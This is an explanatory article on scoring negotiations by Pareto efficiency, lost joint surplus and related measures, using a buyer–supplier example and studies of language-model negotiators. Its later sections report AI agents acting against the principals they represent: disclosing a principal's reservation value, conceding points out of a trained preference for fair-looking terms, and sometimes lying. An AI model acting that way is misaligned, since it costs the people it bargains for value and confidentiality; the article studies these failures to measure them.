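# Pareto Inefficiency and Lost Surplus as Ground Truth for Bargaining Failure

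## What counts as a failed negotiation?

A bargaining failure is a negotiation outcome that the parties had reason to avoid, given their alternatives. The parties may leave without a deal when some deal would have benefited them all. They may agree to one deal when another available deal would have been better for all of them. Or one party may accept terms that leave it worse off than walking away would have. An outsider who knows how much each party values each possible outcome can detect these failures by calculation, without judging who argued well.

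The usual standard is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A related measure, lost surplus, is the difference between the most the parties could have gained together and what they did gain.

Outside the laboratory, observers rarely have the numbers for either test, because usually only the company or government involved knows what a deal is worth to it, and even it may not know. Researchers therefore tend to use made-up negotiations. They give each party a private table of points, let the parties talk, and use the tables to score the result. Psychologists and economists have long done this with people, and AI researchers now do it with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, playing one or both sides.

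### One purchase, nine possible deals

For example, a buyer and a supplier might have to agree on a price and a delivery time. The buyer gets 40 points for a low price, 20 for a middle price and nothing for a high one, plus 60 points for fast delivery, 30 for medium and nothing for slow. The supplier wants the opposite on both issues but weights them differently. It gets 60 points for a high price, 30 for a middle price and nothing for a low one, plus 40 points for slow delivery, 20 for medium and nothing for fast. Each side sees only its own points.

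A package is a complete proposed deal that fixes a level for every issue. If the issues are price and delivery time, "low price" alone is not a package, because neither side can tell what it is worth without knowing the delivery time. Three prices and three delivery times make nine packages.

A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and game theorists call it the disagreement payoff. The fallback determines the party's reservation value, which is the worst terms it can accept without doing worse than its fallback. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, teaching material from MIT, Rowe describes the reservation value as the point at which the alternative becomes preferable to starting or continuing the negotiation. If the buyer could order elsewhere and the supplier could sell elsewhere,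 and each alternative is worth 30 points, then the reservation value for both firms is a package worth 30.

| Price | Delivery | Buyer | Supplier | Joint surplus | At least 30 for both? | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fast | 100 | 0 | 40 | No | Yes |
| Low | Medium | 70 | 20 | 30 | No | No |
| Low | Slow | 40 | 40 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Middle | Fast | 80 | 30 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
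| Middle | Medium | 50 | 50 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Middle | Slow | 20 | 70 | 30 | No | No |
| High | Fast | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| High | Medium | 30 | 80 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| High | Slow | 0 | 100 | 40 | No | Yes |

The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the set of packages that leave every party at least as well off as its fallback. Five of the nine packages qualify, but two of them only match one party's fallback. Middle price with fast delivery gives the supplier the same 30 points it would get without a deal, and high price with medium delivery does the same for the buyer. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests adapted from business-school cases, would exclude these two. It admits only deals that every party strictly prefers to walking away, because an indifferent negotiator may reasonably decline, given the risk and effort of a deal. That rule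 leaves three packages in the zone. The looser rule keeps all five, and the ZOPA then counts as positive if at least one deal in it leaves every party better off. High price with fast delivery does so here, giving each party 60 points.

Joint surplus is each party's payoff minus its fallback, summed over the parties. For high price with fast delivery, it is (60 − 30) + (60 − 30) = 60, the largest in the table. The sum is meaningful only if both sides' points share a unit, such as a thousand dollars of profit per point. It is not meaningful if the buyer's points stand for profit and the supplier's for something like goodwill.

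One package dominates another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. This test doesn't require a shared unit, because it compares the packages separately for each party. The Pareto frontier is the set of packages that no other feasible package dominates. Five of the nine packages lie on it, and three of those are also acceptable to both sides: (60, 60), (80, 30) and (30, 80), with the buyer's points first.

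A high price with fast delivery gives the buyer and the supplier 60 points each, while settling in the middle on both issues gives them 50 each. Two reasonable people might well choose the middle deal, which looks fair and beats the fallback by 20 points each. The other deal is better for both because the buyer cares more about delivery and the supplier cares more about price. Compared with the middle deal, the buyer loses 20 points on price and gains 30 on delivery, while the supplier gains 30 on price and loses 20 on delivery. The opposite trade, a low price with slow delivery, would give them only 40 each.

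A deal on the frontier may not have the largest joint surplus. Middle price with fast delivery, at (80, 30), is 10 points below the best total, but no package dominates it because any change that helps the supplier makes the buyer worse off.

### Three ways to fail, and one way to fail to agree

If the buyer and the supplier break off the talks, each has 30 points, even though three packages would have given both of them more. This is an impasse despite a positive zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). The loss of joint surplus is large, since together they miss out on all 60 points they could have gained.

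A dominated agreement is harder for the negotiators themselves to spot. If they sign the middle deal at (50, 50), both do better than their fallbacks and may be satisfied. Neither has seen the other's payoff table, so neither can know that another deal would have given each of them 10 more points.

A negotiation also fails when a party accepts a deal worth less to it than its fallback. Suppose the supplier agrees to a low price with fast delivery and gets 0 points, when walking away would have paid 30. This deal still passes the efficiency test. It lies on the Pareto frontier, since the buyer has 100 points and any change would cost it some of them, and its joint surplus of 40 equals that of the middle deal. An evaluator who looked only at the frontier or only at the total would miss the problem, so the evaluator also needs to compare each party's payoff with that party's fallback. Economists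 call a deal that fails this comparison a violation of individual rationality. People do strike such deals. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, a review of the research on talks that end without a deal, describe an "agreement bias", in which negotiators value agreement for its own sake or fail to take in all the relevant information. A deal can also be both inefficient and below a party's fallback. Low price with medium delivery, at (70, 20), leaves the supplier below its fallback, and middle price with fast delivery would have given both sides 10 points more.

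If both fallbacks rise to 65, perhaps because each firm has found a better partner elsewhere, no package gives both firms 65. There is then no ZOPA, and any deal would leave at least one firm worse off than walking away. Walking away is the right result, so a score that treated every impasse as a failure would misclassify this one. Schweinsberg and his co-authors cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55 percent of which ended without a deal. That figure alone does not show how many of those negotiations could have produced a sale that benefited both sides.

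Some bargaining tests include cases where the right outcome is no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over 600 product listings. In 200 of them, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so that, in their words, "the rational outcome is no deal". Zhu and colleagues go further and use such a case to screen models, admitting only those that reliably walk away from it.

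Negotiations over price alone can fail in fewer ways. If a seller would take $200 and a buyer would pay $230, every price in the $30 zone between them is efficient, because one side can gain a dollar only if the other loses one. The pair can still miss the deal or settle outside the zone, but they can reach a dominated agreement only if they are negotiating at least two issues, or one issue on which their preferences are not directly opposed.

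Schweinsberg and colleagues object to calling an impasse a failure merely because the bargaining zone was positive. One side may want the impasse, for instance to look tough to the next customer. When they surveyed people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement, respondents described 17 percent of the impasses as wanted by both sides, 39 percent as wanted by one and 44 percent as wanted by neither. The objection is a good one against anyone who infers the zone from two price limits alone, but it has less force if the payoffs include everything the parties care about. Suppose that walking away earns the supplier a reputation worth 35 points on top of its fallback of 30. Its fallback is then 65, and the only package left in the zone, high price with medium delivery, gives the buyer exactly its own fallback of 30. The zone is therefore no longer positive, and the impasse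 no longer counts as a failure. The dispute is about whether the payoff table is complete, which the designer of an invented negotiation can decide but which may be impossible to settle in a real one.

### What "ground truth" means

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answers that researchers check a system's output against. For a negotiation, anyone can calculate the correct label from the two point tables, the two fallbacks, the list of packages and the final result. Everyone who does this will get the same label, and no human or machine judge has to read the transcript.

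This only works if the final result is unambiguous. In free conversation it often isn't, because a remark like "I could perhaps do 200" may be an offer, a hint or just talk. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models make and accept binding offers through structured commands, separate from the chat messages, so that a program could record every agreement. Other properties of a negotiation are harder to measure automatically. Zhu and colleagues compute payoffs by formula, but they had to use other language models to judge how often a model lied, and then check those judgments against human annotators.

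A transcript can also make a negotiation look more successful than it was. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate in 160 pairs over five issues with five levels each, and enumerated all 3,125 possible packages in each scenario to find the exact frontier. The models exchanged packages and made concessions, and 96.2 percent of the pairs reached agreement, but only 0.7 percent of those agreements were on the frontier. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would be on the frontier 1.1 percent of the time, so the models did no better on this test than random selection. The low figure does not prove that they were unusually incompetent, because so few of the packages are on the frontier.

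The label shows that the parties lost value, but not why. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives an example in which one language model played three representatives, each pursuing its own group's interests. A plan needed all three votes, and if the vote failed, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first, who alone could choose what went to the vote, instead proposed one that would give them 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so the groups got the fallback points.

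The payoffs clearly make this an impasse despite a positive ZOPA. The ballot shows that the second representative blocked the deal, but the deal would have left its group nine points worse off, and it had asked for a plan that was good for all three. The first representative may have misjudged how the others would vote, ignored the vote, or simply chosen the plan with the largest payoff for itself. Ali also ran the game with a copy of the proposer that could see how many groups each plan would benefit, and the copy made the same offer. None of these explanations would change the label. The loss also belongs in the first instance to the group as a whole, just as Bergemann and colleagues treat realising the available gains as a property of the buyer and seller as a pair.

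### Why evaluators of language models want such a label

Scoring negotiations from a table of points is appealing partly because a program can do it. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between models, far more than anyone would want to read, and a computed score can also serve as a reward in training. The score is also unaffected by how polite or well argued a transcript is, which might sway a judge.

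This also draws on an older worry from the study of war. Fighting usually destroys resources, so some division of what existed beforehand would usually have left each side with more than it has afterwards. Powell (2006) calls the failure to find that division the inefficiency puzzle of war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the puzzle to AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level, and asks whether very capable systems could still end up in ruinous conflicts with each other. He defines costly conflict as an outcome for which there is an alternative that all the agents involved prefer, and he traces it to causes such as private information and incompatible commitments.

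Under this definition, a conflict does not require hostility. The buyer and the supplier are in conflict if they break off the talks and get (30, 30), or if they agree to the middle deal, because both would prefer (60, 60) to either outcome. An evaluator can therefore use a game about delivery times to look for small, low-stakes instances of the conflicts Clifton worries about. However, a supplier that accepts 0 points is not in a costly conflict in this sense, because the buyer would not trade its 100 points for any other outcome in the table.

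## How do known payoffs make a negotiation scorable?

A table of points shows a negotiator's interests only if the negotiator wants the points. A student playing the buyer has no factory waiting for parts, so she has no reason of her own to care about 60 points for fast delivery. Experimental economists give her a reason by paying her for the points she earns.

### Paying for points

Edward Chamberlin ran markets in his Harvard classroom and published the results in 1948. He gave each seller a card listing the cost of supplying one unit, and each buyer a card listing what a unit was worth. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind such experiments, called induced value theory. Suppose a buyer's card lists $20 and the experimenter promises to pay her the difference between $20 and the price she agrees to. She earns $6 if the price is $14 and $3 if it is $17. The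 goods are imaginary, but she has the same reason to bargain as someone who really values them at $20.

The theory makes a modest assumption, which Smith calls nonsatiation, that a person choosing freely between two options that differ only in the size of the reward always takes the larger one. The experimenter doesn't have to know how much more she enjoys $6 than $3. If M(x) is the money she gets from deal x and U is her satisfaction from money, then U(M(x)) ranks the deals in the same order as M(x), as long as U rises with money. This ranking is enough to identify a dominated agreement, a below-fallback agreement or an impasse despite a positive ZOPA, because these tests depend only on which of two outcomes a given party ranks higher. Because both parties earn dollars, the payments also provide the shared unit needed to calculate joint surplus.

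Economists usually add three conditions. The payment has to depend on the result in a way the subject understands, which rules out a flat fee for turning up. It has to outweigh anything else she might care about during the session, such as finishing early or pleasing the experimenter. She should also know only her own payoffs, because a person who can see what others earn may act out of envy or generosity. Without these precautions the premise may not apply, since two deals nearly always differ in more than the subject's own reward.

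Negotiation exercises adopted the method and replaced the card with a private table of points, or payoff sheet. Their incentives are often weaker than the theory requires. The business-school students in Zhu and colleagues' study received participation credit, feedback, instruction and a chance in a cash lottery. Participation credit gives students no reason to prefer 60 points to 50, so an exercise like this probably relies in part on their wish to do well.

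### Building the payoff sheets

Li and colleagues generate their negotiations with a program that gives each side 100 points to spread over five issues, each with five levels. The buyer and the supplier might receive the following sheets.

| Issue | Buyer wants | Supplier wants | Buyer's maximum | Supplier's maximum | Kind of issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Fast | Slow | 35 | 15 | Tradeable |
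| Price | Low | High | 15 | 35 | Tradeable |
| Payment date | Late | Early | 25 | 25 | Opposed |
| Contract length | Long | Long | 20 | 20 | Compatible |
| Packaging | Premium | Plain | 5 | 5 | Minor |

A party gets the maximum payoff at the level it likes best and nothing at the opposite end. Each step toward its preferred level adds a quarter of the maximum.

The designer first draws the weights. Li and colleagues require that no two weights on a side be equal and that the two sides have different top priorities, so that the question of what the partner wants most has a definite answer.

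The mix of issues determines which failures are possible. If all five issues were like the payment date, every package would give the two sides 100 points in total, so no deal could dominate another. Delivery and price allow the same trade as in the nine-package purchase. Contract length tests whether the parties notice that they both want a long contract. A buyer who assumes that the supplier wants a short one may offer to meet in the middle, and each would then lose 10 points.

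Li and colleagues set each side's fallback at 30 percent of its maximum, which is 30 points here. Meeting in the middle on every issue would give each side 50, so a pair needs little skill to find an acceptable deal. The exercise therefore mostly tests how good the deal is.

Bergemann and colleagues also wanted to test walking away, so they drew the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum at random from ranges that only partly overlap. For a second-hand item listed at $100, the seller's minimum falls between $30 and $45 and the buyer's maximum between $20 and $105. Across their catalogue, about 65 percent of draws allow a deal. Random weights and fallbacks can easily produce a negotiation with no acceptable package, so a designer who wants a particular kind of case has to check each draw.

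Five issues with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible packages. A program adds up each side's points for every package and deletes any package that another dominates. In the example, 49 remain. All of them have the longest contract, because a shorter one gives both sides fewer points. Twenty-five combine the fastest delivery with the highest price and give the parties 140 points between them. These differ only in payment date and packaging, which move points from one side to the other. The other 24 lie towards the two ends of the frontier, where one party gets all the points for payment date, at least half of those for packaging and some of those for the issue its partner cares about most.

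The evaluator can now score any result. After subtracting the fallbacks, the best joint surplus is 140 − 60 = 80. Meeting in the middle on all five issues produces a surplus of only 100 − 60 = 40, so a deal that looks like a reasonable compromise would lose half of the available surplus.

An error in the tables would look like an error by the negotiators, so the generator needs its own tests. Before calling any model, Li and colleagues generated 200 new scenarios and tested them, and any failure would have stopped the study. They checked, among other things, that the weights summed to 100, that both sides' points on the compatible issue rose in the same direction, that the package with the largest total lay on the frontier, and that the ZOPA was not empty.

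### When there are too many packages to list

Ten issues with five levels each make almost 10 million possible packages, which a computer can still list. Fifteen issues make more than 30 billion, and a price that can take any value makes the number infinite.

If points add up across issues, the evaluator does not need to list every package. It can find the largest joint total by picking the level with the most combined points on each issue separately, which in the example takes 25 sums instead of 3,125. The program can also build the frontier one issue at a time. It combines the levels of two issues, discards every dominated combination, then adds the levels of a third issue and discards again. This never discards an efficient package, because a partial package that dominates another still dominates it after the same terms are added to both.

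The shortcut fails when the value of one term depends on another, for instance if fast delivery is useless to the buyer without a long contract. The evaluator may then have to search a sample of packages. Finding a package that is better for both parties proves that the signed deal was dominated, but the deal may be inefficient even if the search finds no such package. The best total found may also be below the true maximum, which would make the computed surplus loss too small.

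A complete list identifies the best deals, but to calculate the best way to bargain, an evaluator also has to fix how the opponent behaves, as *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does by simulating the opponent.

### Offers that a program can read

A score requires a definite final deal, which is why Bergemann and colleagues keep binding offers separate from chat messages. Suppose the two were mixed, and a seller's minimum is $200. The buyer writes that similar items go for $180, and the seller replies that this sounds about right. If a program reads the exchange as a deal at $180, it records a sale below the seller's minimum. If it reads the buyer's remark as a comment on the market, it records no agreement yet. The payoffs are the same under both readings, so the label depends entirely on how the program interprets the remark.

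Keeping binding offers separate from messages lets the models bluff or plead without changing the recorded terms. In Li and colleagues' design, every turn contains a message, a complete package and a decision on whether to accept the other side's current package. Zhu and colleagues let the parties talk freely for up to six rounds, then ask each for the final terms in a fixed format, and a program checks that the two versions match.

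A judge model could instead read the conversation and decide whether the parties have agreed. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains models with conflicting values to agree on a shared plan, uses such a judge and tells it to count an agreement as reached once the main direction is settled, even if the models are still discussing minor details. That may work for shared plans, but a payoff table cannot score an unfinished package. If the buyer and supplier agree on everything except the payment date, the date could still be worth anything from 0 to 25 points to either of them.

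Scoring also depends on the parties being bound by their agreement. If the supplier could accept a package and withdraw the next day, the evaluator wouldn't know whether to score the package or the fallback. If the parties could keep improving a signed deal, a dominated agreement might only be a step toward a better one.

These rules change the task somewhat. A negotiator who has to submit a complete package every turn can't postpone the hard issues, and may stumble on trades they would miss in a looser conversation. Results from structured tests may therefore not carry over to negotiation by email or telephone.

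### When the negotiator wants something else

All of this assumes that the parties are trying to get points. In *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance*, Clyman and Tripp (2000) draw on studies of bargaining, decision-making and fair procedure to argue that this is often false. They use "discrepant values" to mean a gap between what researchers think negotiators are maximising and what negotiators are actually maximising. They conclude that a score which ignores this gap can make good performance look poor, and vice versa.

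The purchase with nine packages illustrates both errors. The middle deal gave each side 50 points, while a high price with fast delivery gave each side 60. Suppose that both negotiators have to defend the contract to colleagues who distrust extreme terms, and that any deal with a term at either end of its range is worth 15 points less to each of them because of the trouble it causes at work. The second deal is then worth only 45 to each, so both prefer the middle one. If they sign the middle deal, the evaluator records a dominated agreement, although they have done as well as they could. If they sign the other, the evaluator records a perfect result, although both would have been better off with the middle deal.

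The same gap can spoil a comparison between groups. Clyman and Tripp warn that when an experiment uses performance scores as its outcome, researchers may report a difference in skill where there is none, or miss one that exists. For example, a course might teach people to care more about their partner's trust, so that they give up points to keep it. Someone who read the points as skill would conclude that the course had made them worse negotiators. Another course might make people both more skilled and more generous, and leave the average score unchanged.

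Schweinsberg and his co-authors raised this objection about impasses, where one party may want the talks to fail, but it applies to every kind of score. A hidden motive undermines a score only if it is strong enough to reverse the ranking of two deals. If extreme terms took 5 points from each negotiator instead of 15, the high price with fast delivery would be worth 55 and would still beat the middle deal. The bigger the gap between what the parties got and what they could have had, the stronger the hidden motive would have to be.

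Private payoff sheets remove some of these motives, because a negotiator who cannot see the other side's points cannot aim for an equal number of points. She can still aim for terms that look equal, such as the middle level on every issue. In the five-issue example, the pair loses half of the joint surplus by settling on those terms.

### Language models are told their payoffs

A language model in one of these tests is given its payoffs in a prompt and receives nothing for earning them. The prompt that Bergemann and colleagues wrote assigns the model a role, states its price limit and payoff formula, forbids deals below the limit, prescribes a calculation before each decision and gives advice on tactics. The model is therefore following an instruction to earn points, whereas Smith's subjects had an incentive to earn them.

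Promising the model something it appears to like may not give it an incentive to follow the instruction. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking that predicted about 94 percent of each model's further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Other language models, not told which outcome was on offer, compared the pieces. Leaving out ties, they chose the piece written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The study didn't test bargaining or payoff sheets, but its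 results suggest that an evaluator should rely more on clear instructions than on imaginary rewards.

Training may also give a model aims that compete with the instruction. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that this can make models agreeable, and suggests that agreeableness, apart from any weakness in reasoning, may lead them to concede early and drift towards terms that look fair.

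Some evidence of such aims comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the behaviour of Gemma, a family of models from Google, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt developed for people:

satisfaction = own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead)

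Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, yet its estimated β was 0.542. Under the formula, a player who is ahead and has a β above one half would rather give a point to the other player than keep it. The player loses one point but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 1.08 points at 0.542 per point. A buyer with this β who could see both columns of the nine-package table would value a deal that gave it 100 points and the other side 0 at only 45.8, compared with 60 for the even deal.

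*Outraged AI* (2025) found a different pattern in four other models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, when they could pay to punish an unfair split. They punished more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost. Punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. These are mostly older models, and the games are much simpler than a five-issue negotiation. Still, one model tolerated nearly any offer while others punished a small inequality, so an evaluator cannot correct the scores by assuming that all models have the same preference for fairness.

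### What training does to predictions about bargaining

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an aligned version from the same developer, which has had further training. Each model read the record of a game up to the point where a human player had to decide, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each possible choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The test covered 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation and in repeated games with a fixed payoff table.

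The base model's probabilities matched the human choices better than the aligned model's in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In bargaining over a sum that lost value each round, base models won 75 comparisons to 4, and in price negotiation they won 25 to 1. This advantage depended on the players having a history with each other. In the first round, the aligned models predicted better, by 61 to 32 in bargaining and 39 to 33 in price negotiation. From the second round on, the base models led by 82 to 4 and 56 to 1. The aligned models also predicted better in games that people played only once and in choices between lotteries.

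Shapira and colleagues conclude that training on human approval pulls a model towards conduct that people endorse, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that people actually use over repeated rounds. This is indirect evidence that trained models bring their own standards to a negotiation, because a model could predict that others will be fair and still bargain hard itself. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An evaluator calculates that equilibrium from the payoffs alone, so this result looks more like attention to the payoffs than an added preference for fairness.

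### Checking whether the points guide the model

An evaluator can reduce the doubt by stating the objective fully. "Get a good deal" doesn't specify how much the other side's welfare counts or whether a quick agreement is worth giving up a few points. A better prompt would tell the model to maximise its own points, ignore the other side's, and walk away with 30 points if it can't get more. If the model then settles for less than it could have had, the low score may reflect a failure to follow instructions, which Bergemann and colleagues also count as a failure of a negotiating agent.

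The evaluator can also test the model outside the negotiation by showing it its payoff sheet and two complete packages and asking which it prefers. A model that picks a 50-point package over a 60-point one has misread the sheet or is pursuing something other than points. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran similar tests with financial assets that varied in expected return and risk. The twelve models they tested nearly always rejected an asset with a lower expected return and a higher risk, and ranked the others consistently. However, reordering the options, or adding a third that no sensible investor would choose, could change how strongly a model favoured one of them. A test with packages should therefore present each pair in both orders.

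All twelve models were also risk-averse when the instruction didn't specify how to treat risk, to degrees that varied by developer. This could affect bargaining. Suppose the buyer can accept the middle deal for 50 points or hold out for 60, but gets 30 if the talks collapse. Holding out has the higher average payoff only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A risk-averse model would want better odds than that, so it might take the 50 points even if it understands the payoffs.

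A model may pass a choice test but not be guided by the points when it negotiates. Buchanan and Foster had each model answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, whereas a negotiation involves many turns of argument. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured were also consistent, but they had no detectable influence on the models' work.

A more direct check is to change the payoffs and run the negotiation again. If the evaluator swaps the weights on the buyer's sheet so that price is worth 35 and delivery 15, a buyer trying to maximize its points should start conceding on delivery and holding firm on price. If it keeps proposing the middle level for everything, something other than the points is driving its offers. Raising the fallback should likewise make it reject deals it used to accept.

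Bergemann and colleagues varied the limits in this way, and the models mostly respected them. When no mutually acceptable price existed, buyers agreed to pay more than their maximum in at most 0.4 percent of negotiations, and the worst-performing seller model went below its minimum in 2.3 percent. But the prompt explicitly forbade such deals. A model can obey a limit without trying to get as far above it as possible, so the check on weights is still needed.

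Training can come closer than a prompt to doing what Smith's payments did. Buchanan and Foster adjusted one model until its choices closely matched a chosen attitude to risk. But the reward has to match the payoff sheet. Bergemann and colleagues first trained models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made deals rarer. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but eroded the gain in surplus. They blame a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, and so taught the models to close. In effect, training gave the models a value that differed from the payoff sheet.

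### The loss to the principal

Suppose these checks are inconclusive, and a model accepts the middle deal because training gave it a preference for even-looking terms. The firm it represents still gets 50 points when 60 were available. A person bargaining for herself can choose to give up her own points for fairness, but a model that does this is giving up points that belong to the firm.

Lawyers already treat human agents this way. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating models against five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence. A program checks the logs for breaches without considering the model's motives. Across 17 models, the rate at which models disclosed their principal's reservation value ranged from 2 to 80 percent of episodes. Disclosure does the same damage whether the model has learned to be open or reveals the value by mistake.

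The comparison of outcomes therefore remains valid despite the objection, as does a ranking of models by how much they earn for the people they represent. But the middle deal does not establish poor bargaining skill, because a model could reach it either by failing to find the better trade or by finding it and choosing to compromise. The principal would have to fix the first problem with better reasoning and the second with clearer instructions or different training.

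In a real negotiation, the points might also misstate what the principal wants. As Buchanan and Foster point out, nobody can specify in advance their preferences over every decision a delegate will face. A buyer might assign 15 points to price but forget to mention that she values a long relationship with the supplier. She might then be happy with a deal that is scored as a loss in the table.

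## Which measure of lost value should be reported?

An evaluator with the payoff tables still has to choose which measure to report, and the usual measures can rank the same two deals in opposite orders. No single measure detects all three kinds of failure, so an evaluation should report at least how often the parties missed an acceptable deal, how often someone accepted a deal worth less than their fallback, and how much value the other agreements left unclaimed. How to measure the unclaimed value depends mainly on whether the two sides' points share a unit.

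### Six measures of one purchase

The impasse rate counts failed talks, but only those that could have succeeded:

impasse rate = impasses despite a positive ZOPA ÷ all negotiations with a positive ZOPA

The calculation should therefore exclude the listings in Bergemann and colleagues' haggling test that had no acceptable price. The rate ignores the terms of a deal, so a pair that always signs the middle deal has a perfect rate.

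The share of attainable joint surplus compares what the parties gained together with the most they could have gained:

share realised = S ÷ S*

S is the joint surplus of the outcome, and S* is the largest joint surplus among the packages that leave neither party below its fallback. In the price-and-delivery purchase, S* is 60. The middle deal produces 40, which is 67 percent of S*. Zhu and colleagues report this ratio, S/S*, as the "normalized total pie".

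The frontier share is the fraction of agreements that lie on the Pareto frontier. It treats an agreement that misses the frontier by one point the same as one that misses it by fifty.

An evaluator can grade outcomes that miss the Pareto frontier by their distance to it. One simple way is to plot the buyer's points against the supplier's and measure the straight-line distance from the outcome to the nearest frontier package. If the outcome is (50, 50) and that package is (60, 60), the distance is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

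Another way to grade a miss is to count the packages that would have been better:

count score = 1 − (packages that dominate the agreement ÷ all possible packages)

Warsitzka (2020) calls this the Pareto efficiency score in *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, a dissertation on negotiations over many issues. He credits it to a 1987 work by Lax and Sebenius and also refers readers to *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies* (Tripp and Sondak, 1992). One of the nine packages dominates the middle deal, so the middle deal scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

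The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of how an arbitrator should choose among efficient deals:

Nash product = (buyer's payoff − its fallback) × (supplier's payoff − its fallback)

| Outcome | Buyer, supplier | Share of joint surplus | On the frontier? | Distance | Count score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price, fast delivery | 60, 60 | 100% | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 900 |
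| Middle price, fast delivery | 80, 30 | 83% | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Middle price, medium delivery | 50, 50 | 67% | No | 14.1 | 0.89 | 400 |
| Low price, slow delivery | 40, 40 | 33% | No | 28.3 | 0.78 | 100 |
| Low price, fast delivery | 100, 0 | 67% | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | −2,100 |
| No deal | 30, 30 | 0% | Not counted | 42.4 | Not counted | 0 |

The dominated middle deal loses 20 points of joint surplus, and the deal at (80, 30) loses 10. The deal at (80, 30) scores better on every measure of the terms except the Nash product, which is 400 for the middle deal and 0 for (80, 30). Because the supplier gains nothing at (80, 30), the Nash product gives that deal the same score as no deal, even though the buyer gains 50 points. The Nash product is higher when gains are more evenly split as well as when they are larger, which may be what an arbitrator wants but is confusing in a measure of loss.

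The deal at (100, 0) gets a perfect score on three of the measures, even though it leaves one firm below its fallback. Its Nash product is negative, but the product is positive when both firms are below their fallbacks. If both fallbacks were 65, the middle deal would have a Nash product of (−15) × (−15) = 225, although both firms should have rejected it. An evaluator therefore has to compare each firm's payoff with its fallback before calculating the product.

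Fallbacks are also easy to leave out. *Dialogue as Discourse*, a paper on computer-scripted conversations, multiplies the raw payoffs, which is harmless if both fallbacks are zero. In its example, the Pareto-optimal outcomes (100, 10) and (50, 50) have products of 1,000 and 2,500, so the even split scores higher. But if the first party could have got 50 elsewhere and the second nothing, the gains are (50, 10) and (0, 50). The products are then 500 and 0, so the uneven split scores higher.

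### If the buyer's points were doubled

If the designer doubles every number on the buyer's sheet, including the fallback, the buyer still ranks the packages the same way and has no reason to bargain differently. But a high price with fast delivery now has a joint surplus of (120 − 60) + (60 − 30) = 90, while a middle price with fast delivery has (160 − 60) + (30 − 30) = 100. The maximum has moved from the first deal, originally worth (60, 60), to the second, originally worth (80, 30). A pair that signs the first deal now captures 90 percent of the maximum joint surplus instead of 100 percent, even though it bargained the same way.

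The restriction to acceptable packages now matters too. Without it, the best package would be a low price and fast delivery, which has a joint surplus of 110, even though the supplier would lose 30 points by signing it.

Doubling one side's points leaves the frontier unchanged, so the frontier share and the count score stay the same. The impasse rate doesn't change either. All the Nash products double, so their order stays the same. But the straight-line distance can be badly misleading, because rescaling can change which frontier package is nearest. For a deal with a low price and slow delivery, the nearest frontier package is normally a high price with fast delivery, which is better for both sides. If the designer triples the buyer's points, the nearest becomes a high price with medium delivery, which the buyer likes less than the original deal.

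The impasse rate, the frontier share and the count score require only each party's own ranking of the outcomes. The Nash product also requires the sizes of each party's gains to be meaningful, though a buyer's point need not be worth the same as a supplier's. Joint surplus and straight-line distance require those points to be worth the same. Even when both parties earn dollars, as in Smith's experiments, a dollar may be worth more to one person than to another.

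The case for joint surplus is strongest when the parties can pay each other. Suppose a point is worth $1,000 to both firms. They could choose a high price with fast delivery and have the supplier pay the buyer $25,000, leaving the buyer with 85 points and the supplier with 35. Both would prefer this to (80, 30), so both could have avoided losing the 10 points. If the firms can't make such payments, the only way to recover those points is to take 20 from the buyer and give the supplier 30. The buyer would refuse, and it is hard to call that refusal a bargaining failure.

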